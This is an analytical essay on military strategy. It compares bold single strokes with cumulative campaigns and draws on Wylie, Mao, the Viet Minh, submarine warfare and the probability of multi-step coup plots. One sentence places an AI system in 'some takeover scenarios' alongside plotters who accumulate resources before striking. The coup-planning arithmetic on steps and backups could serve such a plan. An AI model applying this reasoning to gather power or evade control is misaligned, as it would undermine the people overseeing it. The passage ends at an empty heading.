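A roulette wheel pays the same odds on a bet of one unit as on a bet of 50, whereas the odds of a military operation usually change with its size. Clausewitz's argument suggests that a larger blow may be more likely to succeed. But a larger operation involves more people and more preparation, and either can reveal it to the enemy. A roulette player who bets ten units at a time has a 37 per cent chance of success. If the size of a single bet of everything lowered its chance of winning to 30 per cent, the player would do better with the smaller bets, even though each loses money on average.

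The amount anyone can stake may also be limited. A narrow harbour or a shortage of transport, for example, can keep most of an army out of the first attack. Schweinsberg reports that when the gambler may stake at most a fixed fraction of the goal, such as a tenth or a quarter, she should still bet as much as the rules allow. With a limit of ten units, this gives her a 37 per cent chance at roulette, the best she can get. This may not hold for other limits, and Schweinsberg proves that a slightly smaller bet is sometimes better when the limit is an irrational fraction of the goal. Dubins showed that bold play can also fail to be best when the odds stay below even but vary with how much the gambler has.

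Unlike a roulette wheel, an opponent responds to the gambler. Pontiggia, in *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities*, studies games in which a second player also bets and the odds depend on the size of the bets. In an earlier version by Secchi, the second player tries to keep the first from reaching the goal. Such an opponent may repair and learn between small attacks, which makes a single blow more attractive. But an opponent who expects the blow can prepare for it, and its odds may then be worse than those of the small attacks.

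### Blows that remove the means of reply

In all these games, winning a bet brings the gambler closer to her goal but does not reduce the house's ability to win the next one. A military strike can bring the attacker closer to victory and also weaken the enemy for later battles. If a surprise attack destroys the enemy's aircraft on the ground, the attacker may then have good odds in a long campaign that would have been hopeless the day before.

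Suppose the roulette player can spend 25 of her 50 units on an attempt to change the wheel. If it works, she wins no money, but her chance of winning each later bet rises to 51 per cent. The odds then favour her, so she should switch to small bets, and unit bets take her from 25 units to 100 about 64 per cent of the time. If it fails, bold play with the remaining 25 gives her a 22 per cent chance of reaching 100. If the attempt works 70 per cent of the time, her overall chance is about 52 per cent, compared with 47 per cent from staking everything at once. The attempt is worth making only if it works more than about 59 per cent of the time.

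Nuclear strategists have developed this idea furthest, in the theory of the disarming first strike. A counterforce attack tries to destroy the opponent's nuclear weapons before anyone can launch them. For decades, many theorists thought such an attack could not work against a great power. The political scientist Robert Jervis called their view the "nuclear revolution". As summarised in a policy roundtable from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, this view holds that once a state can retaliate after an attack, a disarming first strike is nearly impossible, and building more or better weapons brings little benefit.

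The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued against this since 2006. In their model of an American first strike on Russia, described in Mother Jones (2006), the attack destroyed the entire Russian arsenal even though they assumed that US weapons would perform worse than anyone should expect. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argue more broadly that technology is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their weapons. According to a Belfer Center policy brief based on the article, greater accuracy threatens hardened silos, and better remote sensing makes mobile launchers easier to find.

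Even a highly reliable attack may leave some targets intact. If a country has 100 separate nuclear targets and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. On average only one target survives, but one may be enough to destroy a city. At 99.9 per cent per target, the chance of destroying all 100 rises to about 90 per cent. Having fewer targets also raises the chance of complete success. At 99 per cent each, an attacker would destroy all of a set of 20 about 82 per cent of the time, which helps to explain why the Belfer Center brief is sceptical of deep arms cuts. The failures would not be independent if a warning let the other side launch or disperse its missiles, because many of the attacks would then fail together.

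Critics of Lieber and Press can accept that arsenals have become more vulnerable. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes the more optimistic view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of retaliation is enough. On that view, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of complete success is still unacceptable, since it carries a 10 per cent chance of losing at least one city. A leader convinced that the other side was about to attack might accept that risk. Japan's leaders made the same kind of argument in 1941, and it is only as good as the reasons for thinking that war is unavoidable.

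## The case for accumulating first and striking later

In the arguments for many small actions and for one large one, each action's odds of success are fixed. A commander who can change those odds can weaken the enemy with small actions, then attempt the large one once it is likely to succeed. Wylie, who distinguished the two patterns, thought most wars combined them.

### Wylie on interdependence

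In the passage of his book that CIMSEC reprints, Wylie wrote that cumulative and sequential strategies are "usually interdependent in their strategic result". He meant that their effects depended on each other, though the two could be run separately. Jones reports that Wylie's 1952 article described the submarine campaign and the island advances as simultaneous but independent. A submarine captain did not need to know which island the marines would attack next, but the ships he sank could leave that island's garrison short of fuel and ammunition.

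Wylie doubted that small actions could decide a war alone. Milevski quotes his judgement, from the 1960s, that no cumulative strategy had succeeded by itself in any major case. According to Holmes, Wylie preferred to combine the two approaches, so that repeated sequential blows would show the enemy it was likely to lose while cumulative operations reduced its capacity to resist those blows.

According to Defense.info, Wylie thought that when a side used both kinds of strategy, the strength of the cumulative one often determined whether it succeeded. In his September 1952 lecture, he said that navies usually win through slow stifling combined with a few critical thrusts. Historians notice the thrusts because they are spectacular, but he thought they would not be critical without the "constant tightening of the screws" beforehand.

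Wylie's doubt about purely cumulative strategies is weaker evidence against them than it seems. Almost every large war includes some campaign for territory, so cumulative strategies have rarely been tested alone.

### Taking, protecting and hurting

Milevski offered an explanation for Wylie's doubt. In his 2011 essay, he borrowed the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that force can be used to take, protect or hurt. In a 2012 article that CIMSEC's essay quotes, he argued that a sequential strategy uses force to take and protect, while a cumulative strategy uses it to inflict damage.

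An army that captures a capital changes who governs it, whether or not the old government agrees. Submarines that sink tankers may make the war painful or even hopeless for the enemy, but they leave its government in place, and that government still has to decide to stop fighting. Zilincik (2026), in *Legacies Worth Considering*, finds a similar view among naval theorists from Alfred Thayer Mahan and Corbett onwards. They generally treated denying control to an enemy as something a weaker side did out of necessity, and often as a first step towards taking control itself.

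In January 2015, Holmes applied the argument to the air campaign against the Islamic State. He asked which army would retake the ground while aircraft attacked from above, and he did not expect the coalition to win a final victory without one. Later events supported him. Iraqi forces retook Mosul in July 2017 and a Kurdish-led force took Raqqa that October, both with heavy air support.

However, Milevski's distinction leaves out much of what a side can accumulate. A rebel movement can recruit 500 people and store rifles for them without hurting anyone. These gains are still cumulative in Wylie's sense, since losing one recruit doesn't cancel the others. The gains may also enable the movement to take a city later. Accumulation can therefore prepare for a stroke by strengthening the attacker as well as by weakening the defender.

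### Sequential operations with cumulative effects

The large blow may also have to come first, as in Eno's mixed type, where sequential operations have cumulative effects. His best example is the American capture of the Mariana Islands in 1944. On 19 June, US carrier pilots shot down 397 Japanese aircraft and lost 25 of their own. By the end of the battle, Japan had also lost 445 pilots.

The B-29 bombers based on the islands burned cities and, from March 1945, dropped thousands of mines to close the Shimonoseki Strait, a main route for Japanese shipping. Taking the islands was one stage in an ordered advance, and it allowed both of these new cumulative campaigns to begin, so "accumulate, then strike" is only one possible order.

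Eno's account of the Philippines shows how a side that is already winning can strike more often than it needs to. He thinks the invasion of Leyte was justified because it drew out the Japanese fleet, which the US Navy destroyed in October 1944. He argues that American commanders should then have called off further landings in the Philippines. They invaded Luzon instead. American forces suffered 49,000 casualties there, and four American divisions were still fighting on the island when Japan surrendered.

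### Mao's three stages

Mao Zedong set out the best-known plan for accumulating first and striking later in *On Protracted War*, lectures he gave in 1938, a year after Japan's full-scale invasion of China. He expected the war to have three stages. In the first, Japan would attack and the Chinese would retreat, giving up territory to preserve their armies. In the second, Japan would have too few troops to advance further and would try to hold what it had taken, while Chinese guerrillas attacked its supply lines and outposts and China built up new forces. In the third, China's regular armies would go on the offensive and drive the Japanese out.

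Mao thought the second stage would be the hardest and would decide the outcome. As Holmes summarises the theory in The Diplomat, Japan's only advantage was military superiority, whereas China had territory, resources and manpower that it could use given enough time. Chinese forces would therefore refuse a decisive battle and attack only isolated or outmatched units. Meanwhile, their leaders would recruit, establish base areas and gather supplies until the balance of strength shifted.

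Holmes sums up the insurgent's strategy as "start cumulative, go sequential". The slogan fits Mao's second and third stages better than his first, in which Mao gave the main role to regular armies fighting a mobile retreat. It is a closer fit for the many insurgents who begin with no army.

The war with Japan did not test the third stage. Japan surrendered in 1945 to the Allies, who had defeated it mainly in the Pacific, while more than a million Japanese troops were still in China. Mao's forces carried out their final offensive later, against the Chinese Nationalists in the civil war that ended in 1949.

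### How the Viet Minh made the transition

The Viet Minh, the communist-led movement that fought France for control of Vietnam from 1946 to 1954, followed a plan much like Mao's and tried to enter the last stage too early. When the fighting spread to Hanoi in December 1946, the movement's leaders withdrew to the northern mountains. They organised villages, ambushed convoys and avoided large battles. The movement was still vulnerable, and in October 1947 French paratroopers landed near its headquarters and nearly captured Ho Chi Minh, its leader, and Vo Nguyen Giap, its military commander.

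After the communist victory in China in 1949, the Viet Minh received weapons, training and advisers across the Chinese border. Giap formed divisions of regular troops. In the autumn of 1950, they attacked the French posts along the border and destroyed the columns retreating from them. France lost about 6,000 soldiers, and the Viet Minh gained secure supply routes.

Giap decided it was time for a general offensive. In January 1951, he sent two divisions, some 20,000 soldiers, against Vinh Yen, a town about 50 kilometres from Hanoi. His troops had been winning in forested hills, where the French could make little use of aircraft and artillery. Now they had to cross open ground. The new French commander, Jean de Lattre de Tassigny, flew in reinforcements and ordered every available aircraft to bomb the attackers. Many of the planes dropped napalm. The French estimated that about 6,000 Viet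 Minh were killed. Giap attacked the lowlands twice more by June and failed both times.

The Viet Minh lost thousands of trained soldiers in the offensive and postponed any attempt on Hanoi, but the war continued. Giap returned to guerrilla attacks and to battles in the hills, where he could withdraw if they went badly. His base areas and the route to China remained intact, so he could rebuild the divisions.

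In November 1953, French paratroopers occupied Dien Bien Phu, a remote valley near Laos where they depended on an airstrip for supplies. Giap planned to storm it in January 1954, then called off the attack because he was not certain of winning. His troops pulled their guns back and spent weeks digging them into the surrounding hillsides, while porters brought up ammunition and rice. The assault began on 13 March. Viet Minh artillery soon closed the airstrip, and the garrison fell on 7 May. France agreed in July to leave the northern half of Vietnam.

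### Choosing the moment

The simple firefight model, in which every soldier disables enemies at the same rate, shows how accumulating forces first protects a large attack against underestimating the enemy. Suppose 14,000 rebels attack a town that they believe 12,000 soldiers are defending. If they are right, they win and have about 7,200 left. If the government has brought in another 4,000 without their knowledge, it wipes out the rebels and has about 7,700 soldiers left. If the rebels had waited until they had 20,000, they would have beaten even the reinforced garrison, with 12,000 left.

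Rebels cannot know in advance how large an advantage they need. A general or plotter who gathers resources before striking has to judge the opponent's reserves as well as its visible strength, and so does an AI system in some takeover scenarios. Success in small actions is an unreliable guide because the attacker chose them for their good odds. Giap could learn little from his victories on the border about how his divisions would fare in open country under air attack.

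Waiting for a wider margin carries its own risk, since the opponent may find the movement or recover in the meantime. A movement with a 60 per cent chance of surviving its build-up and an 80 per cent chance of then winning the final battle has only a 48 per cent chance overall. It would do better to attack immediately if that gave it an even chance. The combined strategy can fail during the long build-up or in the final battle, so it is worth choosing only if the build-up improves the odds of winning that battle enough to outweigh the added risk.

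Weaker sides often have some control over the timing of the fighting. In The Diplomat, Holmes notes that communist forces in the later American war in Vietnam decided when most engagements began and ended. The United States had sequential options, such as invading North Vietnam, but passed them up for sound political and strategic reasons. It seldom lost a battle, but it could not force the kind of war in which its strength would have been decisive.

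The right time to strike may also depend on whether an outside army can help. Wylie argued that modern weapons had become too complex and expensive for most rebels to make or steal, so a revolt needed an army's support. He said outsiders should not encourage one until "an adequate and sympathetic ground force" was close enough to help. The Polish Home Army rose against the Germans in Warsaw on 1 August 1944, as Soviet troops approached the city. The Soviet army was strong enough to help but was not sympathetic to the rising. It gave little support, and the Germans crushed the rising in 63 days.

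A mistimed strike does less harm if the attacker has not risked what he needs to keep accumulating. Wylie admired Britain's conduct against Napoleon partly for this reason. Britain never committed itself to a single plan for winning the war, so it could abandon a landing and wait for another opportunity. Giap had a similar fallback in 1951. Plotters who have spent ten years placing friends in the army usually have no such fallback, because a failed coup exposes those friends and the government can remove them all.

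In its extreme form, the combined strategy would almost settle the outcome before the final blow. Milevski (2019), in *Western strategy's two logics*, quotes the French philosopher François Jullien's account of classical Chinese strategy, in which strategists tried to shape conditions before a battle so that the battle itself would never be the decisive and risky moment. Giap's delay at Dien Bien Phu was a step in this direction. It worked partly because the French stayed where they were. An opponent freer to move might have used the extra weeks to escape or attack.

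### Wars that end without a final stroke

Accumulated pressure is sometimes enough to force a settlement, a task Wylie usually assigned to an army. In his account of the Anglo-Dutch Wars of the seventeenth century, the Dutch saw that English control of the sea would let England destroy their trade, and they came to terms before it had done so, to avoid further losses.

Japan's surrender in 1945 is a less certain example. Wylie called economic suffocation the main instrument that forced Japan to submit, but later claimed that no cumulative strategy had succeeded alone. Both statements can be true if the advance across the Pacific made the suffocation possible. The planned invasion of Japan never took place. Eno describes how US Navy leaders wanted to rely on a blockade, while Army leaders thought it would take far too long, if it worked at all. The war did not settle their dispute, because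 two atomic bombs and the Soviet Union's entry into the war came within four days of one another in August. Those were also large blows, though neither involved taking the home islands.

Algeria's war of independence from France, from 1954 to 1962, is a clearer case. By 1960, the French army had broken up most of the large rebel units inside the country. The rebels never defeated the army in a final offensive, but they kept the war going, and it divided France and turned part of the French army against its own government. France negotiated, and Algeria became independent in July 1962.

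France could leave Algeria and still survive as a state. An opponent that can withdraw may stop fighting when its losses outweigh what it hopes to keep, but a government defending its own capital has much more to lose by giving up. The Afghan insurgents Milevski discussed in 2011 faced both kinds of opponent. Two decades of small attacks helped persuade the United States to leave, under an agreement it signed with the Taliban in February 2020. The Taliban still had to take the cities to remove the Afghan government. They captured the first provincial capital on 6 August 2021 and entered Kabul nine days later, after many garrisons had surrendered without a fight.

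## Does accumulation really make the details unimportant?

Good and bad luck cancel out over many small actions only if the actions fail for unrelated reasons. In 1942, American submarine crews fired torpedoes at Japanese ships thousands of miles apart, and many of the torpedoes failed because they ran too deep. Every boat carried torpedoes with this fault, so its effects did not cancel out over many attacks.

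### What a small correlation does

Correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two results move together. It is 0 for unrelated results and 1 for results that always match. The variance of a total is the square of its standard deviation, so for independent raids it is *n*σ². If every pair of raids has correlation ρ, the product of their deviations averages ρσ² instead of zero. A total of *n* raids has *n*(*n* − 1) of these products, counting each pair twice, so its variance becomes:

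*n*σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 400 raids and a 30 per cent chance of success in each, σ² is 0.21, and the variances of the individual raids add up to 84. If the correlation between any two raids is 0.05, the 159,600 covariance terms add about 1,676, which raises the standard deviation of the total from about 9 sinkings to about 42. The navy still expects 120 sinkings, but its chance of at least 100 falls from about 98.5 per cent to about 68 per cent, provided the totals still roughly follow a normal distribution.

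A correlation of 0.05 is easy to miss, because when one raid succeeds, the chance that another does rises only from 30 to 33.5 per cent. It still has a large effect because it applies to every pair of raids, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of raids.

| Raids | Standard deviation as a share of expected sinkings, independent raids | The same, with a correlation of 0.05 | Number of independent raids that would be as reliable |
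|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 82% | 3.5 |
| 100 | 15% | 37% | 17 |
| 400 | 8% | 35% | 19 |
| 1,600 | 4% | 34% | 20 |

After the first hundred raids, further raids sink more ships but make the average result barely more predictable. However many raids the navy sends, that average can never be more predictable than the average of 20 independent raids (1/ρ).

The source of the correlation also matters. Suppose the navy has one type of torpedo, which is equally likely to be good, giving each raid a 40 per cent chance of a sinking, or bad, giving each a 20 per cent chance. The average is still 30 per cent and the correlation is just under 0.05. But the chance of at least 100 sinkings is now about 50 per cent, because a navy with good torpedoes almost always reaches 100 and one with bad torpedoes almost never does. The quality of the torpedo therefore decides the campaign, even though the result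 of any single raid is still unimportant.

A common cause like this does less harm if someone finds it early. If the navy repairs the bad torpedo after 200 raids, it can expect 120 sinkings and has about a 99 per cent chance of reaching 100. If it repairs the torpedo after 300 raids, that chance is about 52 per cent.

Correlation hurts only a side that expects to pass its threshold. If the navy needed 140 sinkings, independent raids would reach that number about 2 per cent of the time, and the correlated raids about 32 per cent of the time. As in bold play, a side that will probably fall short benefits from a wider spread of results.

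### American submarines against Japanese shipping

The United States had 51 submarines in the Pacific when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, 39 of them modern, and only about a third could be on patrol at a time. By the end of the war, 288 had served. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, they attacked 4,112 merchant ships and sank 1,113, or 27 per cent. The National Park Service's *The Silent Service* counts 1,600 war patrols. The submarine force lost 52 boats and about 3,500 men.

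Published figures for the Japanese tonnage sunk by American submarines differ by a factor of two. The National Park Service credits them with 10.5 million tons, but the Joint Army-Navy Assessment Committee's *Japanese Naval and Merchant Shipping Losses During World War II* (1947) gives that figure as the total for all Japanese ships lost to all causes. Its *Summaries of Japanese Shipping Losses* attribute about 4.8 million tons of merchant shipping to American submarines, or 5.3 million with warships included. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) supports the lower figure, estimating that Japan lost the use of 8.9 million tons of merchant shipping, 54.7 per cent of it, or about 4.9 million tons, to submarines.

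Japan began the war with about 6 million tons of merchant shipping and built, captured or requisitioned another 4.1 million. Pearsall (1994), in *The Effects of the World War II Submarine Campaigns*, compares what Japan lost with what it built. In 1942, new ships replaced 27 per cent of the tonnage lost. Japan then expanded its shipyards, but in 1943 it built only 769,000 tons and lost 1.8 million.

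Submarines did not produce this result alone. Japan built 1,226 merchant ships during the war and lost about 1,150 to American submarines and 1,108 to everything else. Its yards could have replaced the number of ships lost to either, but not both. Pearsall warns that this is speculative, since Japan might not have expanded its yards without the submarine threat. Submarines did sink about 1.65 million tons more than the yards built, but that was only about a quarter of the original fleet's tonnage over nearly four years.

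The different kinds of attack also made one another more effective. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey notes that convoys gave some protection against submarines but were easier targets for aircraft. Ships that sheltered from submarines in crowded harbours were vulnerable to carrier raids, and mines pushed ships out of shallow water towards the submarines. A planner who measured the average effect of each weapon separately would have missed these interactions.

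Counting the ships sunk also leaves out some of the damage. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The War Against Japanese Transportation* (1947), a voyage from Japan to Singapore took less than ten days early in the war but as long as 24 days in late 1944, because convoys stayed close to the coast and often stopped at night. Imports of 16 major commodities fell from 20 million tons in 1941 to 10 million in 1944, and to 2.7 million in the first half of 1945.

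### The torpedo as a common cause

The Naval Submarine League lists three faults in the Mark 14 torpedo. It ran 10 to 11 feet deeper than its setting, tended to explode too early, and often failed to explode when it struck a ship. Some of these faults concealed others. For example, when a torpedo passed under a ship, the submarine's crew could not learn whether it would have exploded on contact.

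Captains complained from the start. On one patrol by the submarine Drum, 9 of 23 torpedoes failed. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance blamed the captains' aim. Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines based in Australia, had a crew fire torpedoes into a fishing net and confirmed that they ran too deep. The early explosions came from a magnetic device meant to set off the torpedo beneath a ship's keel. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* describes how Lockwood used his captains' reports and decoded Japanese messages to get permission to switch it off. The order came on 24 June 1943, and the weakness of the contact exploder became obvious only after that. Submarines began leaving Pearl Harbor with redesigned firing pins at the end of September.

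Correcting all three faults had taken 21 months. Submarines sank about 44,000 tons of merchant shipping a month in the first eleven months of the war, and about 215,000 a month from November 1943 to August 1944. The repairs cannot explain the whole increase, because the fleet had also grown, more aggressive captains had replaced timid ones, and in early 1943 American analysts broke the code Japan used to route its merchant ships.

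The broken code was a common cause of Japanese shipping losses. Convoys reported their noon positions in it every day, so it could reveal the course of a ship near Truk and of another near Formosa. Merchant captains could sail separately and vary their routes, but they had all lost the protection of the same code.

The American campaign survived its bad torpedoes largely because Japan made poor use of the delay. Regular convoys did not begin until 1943, and then only on the Singapore route. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, only about 25 vessels regularly escorted convoys until about March 1944. The number passed 150 by the end of that year, but many escorts were small and lacked good equipment for detecting submarines. The Americans had almost two years to find the fault, during which a better-prepared opponent might have killed many more of their crews.

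### German U-boats against Allied shipping

Germany fought the same kind of submarine campaign as the United States and lost, although it sank far more shipping. According to the National Park Service, American submarines sank 180 ships totalling 725,000 tons in 1942, while German U-boats sank 1,160 ships totalling more than 6 million tons.

The German navy had 57 U-boats in 1939, of which 26 could operate in the Atlantic. Karl Dönitz, who commanded them, wanted 300, enough to keep 90 at sea in the North Atlantic. During the first year of the war, he never had more than seven or eight at sea.

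German planners thought in terms of drift. Early in 1942, Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, calculated that the Allies would build 7 million tons of shipping that year, so the U-boats had to sink about 600,000 tons a month to keep pace. This calculation held only if the rate of building stayed fixed, but American yards cut the time to build a Liberty ship, a standard freighter, from about 250 days in 1941 to about 42 days in late 1943. To match American building alone in 1943, Germany would have had to sink more than a million tons a month.

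| Year | Japanese tonnage lost | Japanese tonnage built | Allied tonnage lost | US tonnage built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 0.95 million | 0.26 million | 8.2 million | 5.3 million |
| 1943 | 1.8 million | 0.77 million | 3.6 million | 12.4 million |
| 1944 | 3.8 million | 1.7 million | 1.4 million | 11.6 million |

The figures come from Pearsall, who labels the losses in the last two columns as American, but they must include other countries' ships, because the same series includes more than 4 million tons lost in 1940, when the United States was not at war. The building figures appear to cover only American yards, so the Allies' position was probably somewhat better than the table shows.

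American shipbuilders also accepted a common cause of failure in exchange for speed. A standard design gives every copy the same weaknesses, and *Merchant Ship Attrition* (Buck, 1986) reports that about a tenth of Liberty ships developed cracks and one in thirty had major fractures. The yards built more than 2,700 of them, so a weakness that seriously damaged a few per cent was tolerable, though one that broke up half of them would not have been.

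Convoys involved a similar trade-off. When ships sail together, a single attack can destroy most of them, and one convoy in January 1943 lost 78 per cent of its ships. But convoys lowered the average loss. In early 1942, North Atlantic convoys lost 5.5 per cent of their ships, compared with 14.6 per cent for ships sailing alone from Halifax and Freetown. Because the Allies ran many convoys, a disaster to one mattered less than the lower average.

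### The reversal of spring 1943

In March 1943, U-boats sank more than 600,000 tons of shipping, about what Raeder had asked for. In May, they sank less than half as much, and Germany lost about 40 boats. On 24 May, Dönitz ordered the U-boats to leave the North Atlantic convoy routes.

Several Allied improvements took effect at about the same time. In December 1942, after a ten-month gap, British codebreakers regained access to the U-boats' Enigma messages, which helped the Admiralty steer convoys around waiting groups of U-boats. Aircraft carried a new short-wave radar that the U-boats' warning receivers could not detect. Long-range bombers and small aircraft carriers covered the middle of the ocean, where U-boats had been safe from air attack. The Allies also had enough escorts to form groups that could reinforce a threatened convoy and stay behind to hunt U-boats. Historians still disagree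 about how much each improvement contributed.

All the U-boats were vulnerable to this because they operated in the same way. They received orders through the same cipher system and used radio to gather for attacks. They spent much of their time on the surface because they had to recharge their batteries and were slow underwater. Sending more boats did not reduce these weaknesses. Over the whole war, Germany built boats faster than it lost them, but it ran short of trained crews, and the tonnage sunk per boat had been falling long before 1943. By Pearsall's figures, each boat in 1942 sank a tenth of the tonnage that each of the few boats in service early in the war had sunk.

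Pearsall argues that shipbuilding ultimately decided the campaign, and the timing supports him. New ships were already outpacing losses in the Atlantic by the end of 1942, so the Allied fleet would have kept growing even if sinkings had continued at the March 1943 rate. The U-boat campaign was already losing ground on average, and the reversal that spring left it hardly able to continue. The reversal also saved many crews and cargoes, which tonnage comparisons leave out.

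Buck criticises later naval writers for treating the U-boats' best months as typical. One of his examples is the first half of 1942, when a few boats sank 450 ships, many off an American coast that had neither convoys nor a proper blackout. A success rate from such a period is weak evidence about the next one, because the opponent has strong reasons to change whatever made it possible. The square-root argument depends on a stable average, and an opponent can remove that stability by adapting faster than the attacker.

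### Counting towards an unknown threshold

A commander may be able to predict how much damage a campaign will do without knowing how much will make the enemy give up. Suppose a navy expects 120 sinkings from 400 independent raids, and the enemy will give up after some number between 60 and 180. If the navy considers every number in that range equally likely, its chance of winning is 50 per cent, even though it can predict its own total quite closely. Another hundred raids would raise the chance to 75 per cent, but a better forecast of the number of sinkings would not raise it.

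Japan's economy shows why the threshold is hard to see from outside. By late 1943, Japan had nearly a million tons less shipping than it needed to run its economy. Yet its aircraft production rose from 700 a month in the summer of 1942 to 2,572 in September 1944. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey explains that stockpiles delayed the effects of the blockade, while planners diverted scarce steel from tanks, trucks and civilian goods to the most urgent weapons. Total war production did not begin to fall until November 1944. Anyone who judged the campaign by Japanese aircraft production would have concluded that it was failing during its most destructive year.

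American planners did underestimate the damage, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's study of transport. By the spring of 1945, Japan depended almost entirely on its railways to move fuel, food and troops. The study argues that attacks on a few vulnerable lines might have brought an earlier surrender, but presents this as conjecture. Its criticism of the planners is better supported, since they were still attacking oil targets after the loss of shipping had made most of those attacks unnecessary.

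An economy may also lose the ability to support a war well before its leaders stop fighting. Japanese officials who had the economic figures saw disaster coming by mid-1944, more than a year before the surrender. One Japanese witness told American interrogators that he had known the merchant fleet was shrinking but had liked to believe official statements that Japan was winning.

An attacker who cannot see the threshold may also stop too soon. In early 1941, Winston Churchill's war cabinet regarded the shipping losses as a mortal danger. Pearsall thinks Germany was close to starving Britain into defeat and did not realise it. Hitler gave priority to invading the Soviet Union, and in December 1941 the navy sent 30 U-boats, half the number it could keep at sea, to the Mediterranean. Nobody can say how close Britain came to defeat, because the pressure eased first.

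Commanders who cannot observe the threshold tend to count what they can observe, and the people who supply the count have reasons to distort it. The Naval History and Heritage Command reports that some American submarine captains who had secretly switched off their magnetic exploders exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they were firing more torpedoes at each ship. Honest reports were also unreliable. Dudley Morton, one of the most successful captains, claimed five ships on one patrol and eight on the next, but Japanese records later showed three and nine.

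In Vietnam, the body count became the main measure of the war. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces there from 1964 to 1968, looked for a "crossover point" at which the communists would lose soldiers faster than they could replace them. This was a sensible definition of positive drift, but he had to estimate it from these counts. Officers' careers could depend on high numbers, and units often counted dead civilians as enemy soldiers.

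Drift is the difference between two large numbers, so a moderate error in either can reverse its sign. Suppose units report 10,000 enemy dead a month while the enemy recruits 8,000. The enemy army appears to be shrinking by 2,000 a month, but if only 7,000 of the dead were soldiers, it is growing by 1,000.

The communists could also change both numbers. They could reduce their losses by avoiding battle and draw replacements from the roughly 200,000 young men who reached military age in North Vietnam each year. In April 1967, Westmoreland told President Lyndon Johnson that the crossover point appeared to have arrived in most of the country. Nine months later, the communists attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in the Tet offensive. They lost tens of thousands of soldiers, so by the body count these were among the best weeks of the war for the United States. But the offensive persuaded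 many Americans that the war could not be won without unacceptable sacrifice, and in March 1968 Johnson limited the bombing of North Vietnam and offered to negotiate.

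## How far does a single stroke depend on particulars?

If a plan has eight necessary steps, and each works 90 per cent of the time once the earlier ones have worked, the whole plan works 0.9^8, or about 43 per cent, of the time. A plan can therefore be likely to fail even when every step looks safe. The usual objection to single strokes starts from this arithmetic. In a campaign of 400 raids, it hardly matters which ones fail, but in a coup or a surprise attack, one obstacle as small as a locked door may ruin everything, and planners cannot foresee every such obstacle.

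Small errors in estimating each step's chance of success compound into a large error about the whole plan. A plan with eight steps has a 66 per cent chance of success if each step works 95 per cent of the time, but only a 17 per cent chance if each works 80 per cent of the time.

### Spare means and second chances

The figure of 43 per cent applies if the plotters have only one way to do each step and one attempt at it. If they have two independent ways to do each step, each with a 90 per cent chance of working, a step fails only when both ways fail, which happens 1 per cent of the time. All eight steps then succeed 0.99^8, or about 92 per cent, of the time.

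Plotters need far fewer spares if each spare can be used at any step. One reserve company that can retry any one failed step raises the plan's chance of success from 43 to 77 per cent, and a second raises it to 93 per cent.

| Arrangement | Chance that all eight steps succeed |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each step | 43% |
| One spare attempt, for use at any step | 77% |
| Two spare attempts, for use at any step | 93% |
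| Two independent ways to do every step | 92% |
| Two ways to do every step, but half of the failures defeat both | 65% |

A margin of force has the same effect. If an attack needs eight squadrons to reach the target and the attacker sends ten, each with a 90 per cent chance of arriving, at least eight arrive 93 per cent of the time.

The last row of the table shows how much depends on the backups being independent. A second radio transmitter adds little if both need the same power station. A reserve company also needs time to learn that a step has failed and to get there, and a coup may leave it very little. Backups also bring more people into the plot. In the example with two ways to do every step, they stop being worthwhile once each one adds a roughly 9 per cent chance of exposing the plot.

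### Multiplying stages that do not exist

A critic can make almost any plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The multiple stage fallacy*, cites a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. An even chance at each gave Trump about a 2 per cent chance overall. Trump won the nomination the following year. One result can't show that 2 per cent was wrong, but Yudkowsky objects to the method as well as the number.

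His main complaint, quoted in jefftk's blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that forecasters tend to judge each stage from where they stand today, when they should judge the fourth stage, for example, as it would look if the first three had already gone well. People who have learned to fear overconfidence also hesitate to write down 90 or 95 per cent, even when that is the right number. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, notes that in late March 2016 prediction markets gave Trump about a 75 per cent chance of winning the nomination. That implied about an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 per cent chance of then getting through the convention.

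Coup plots show why the conditions matter. If the army is disaffected, each of a plot's eight steps might work 98 per cent of the time, and if it is loyal, 82 per cent. When both are equally likely, each step has an average chance of 90 per cent. Eight independent steps with that chance would all work about 43 per cent of the time, but the whole plot works about 53 per cent of the time, because early successes are evidence that the army is disaffected. The torpedo defect made a campaign of many attacks less reliable, but a similar common cause makes a chain of steps more likely to succeed, because more of the failures fall in plans that another failure would have ruined anyway.

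Splitting a step into smaller ones should not change its odds. If plotters have a 90 per cent chance of seizing a radio station, and seizing it means reaching the building, passing the guard, finding an engineer and starting the transmitter, each part must have a chance of about 97 per cent. An analyst who gives each part a 90 per cent chance will get 66 per cent for the whole seizure.

Multiplication is still valid. If a plan needs four things to happen, the chance that all four happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. This is a theorem, so mistakes come from using the wrong numbers or including steps the plan could do without. A useful test for each step is whether the plan would fail without it.

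The calculation with two ways per step can be misused in the opposite way. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing many alternative routes to an event can inflate its estimated probability. Ten independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give a 65 per cent chance that at least one works, but if each route's true chance is 3 per cent, the combined chance is only 26 per cent. Planners who take comfort in a long list of backups may be making this mistake.

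### How often coups succeed

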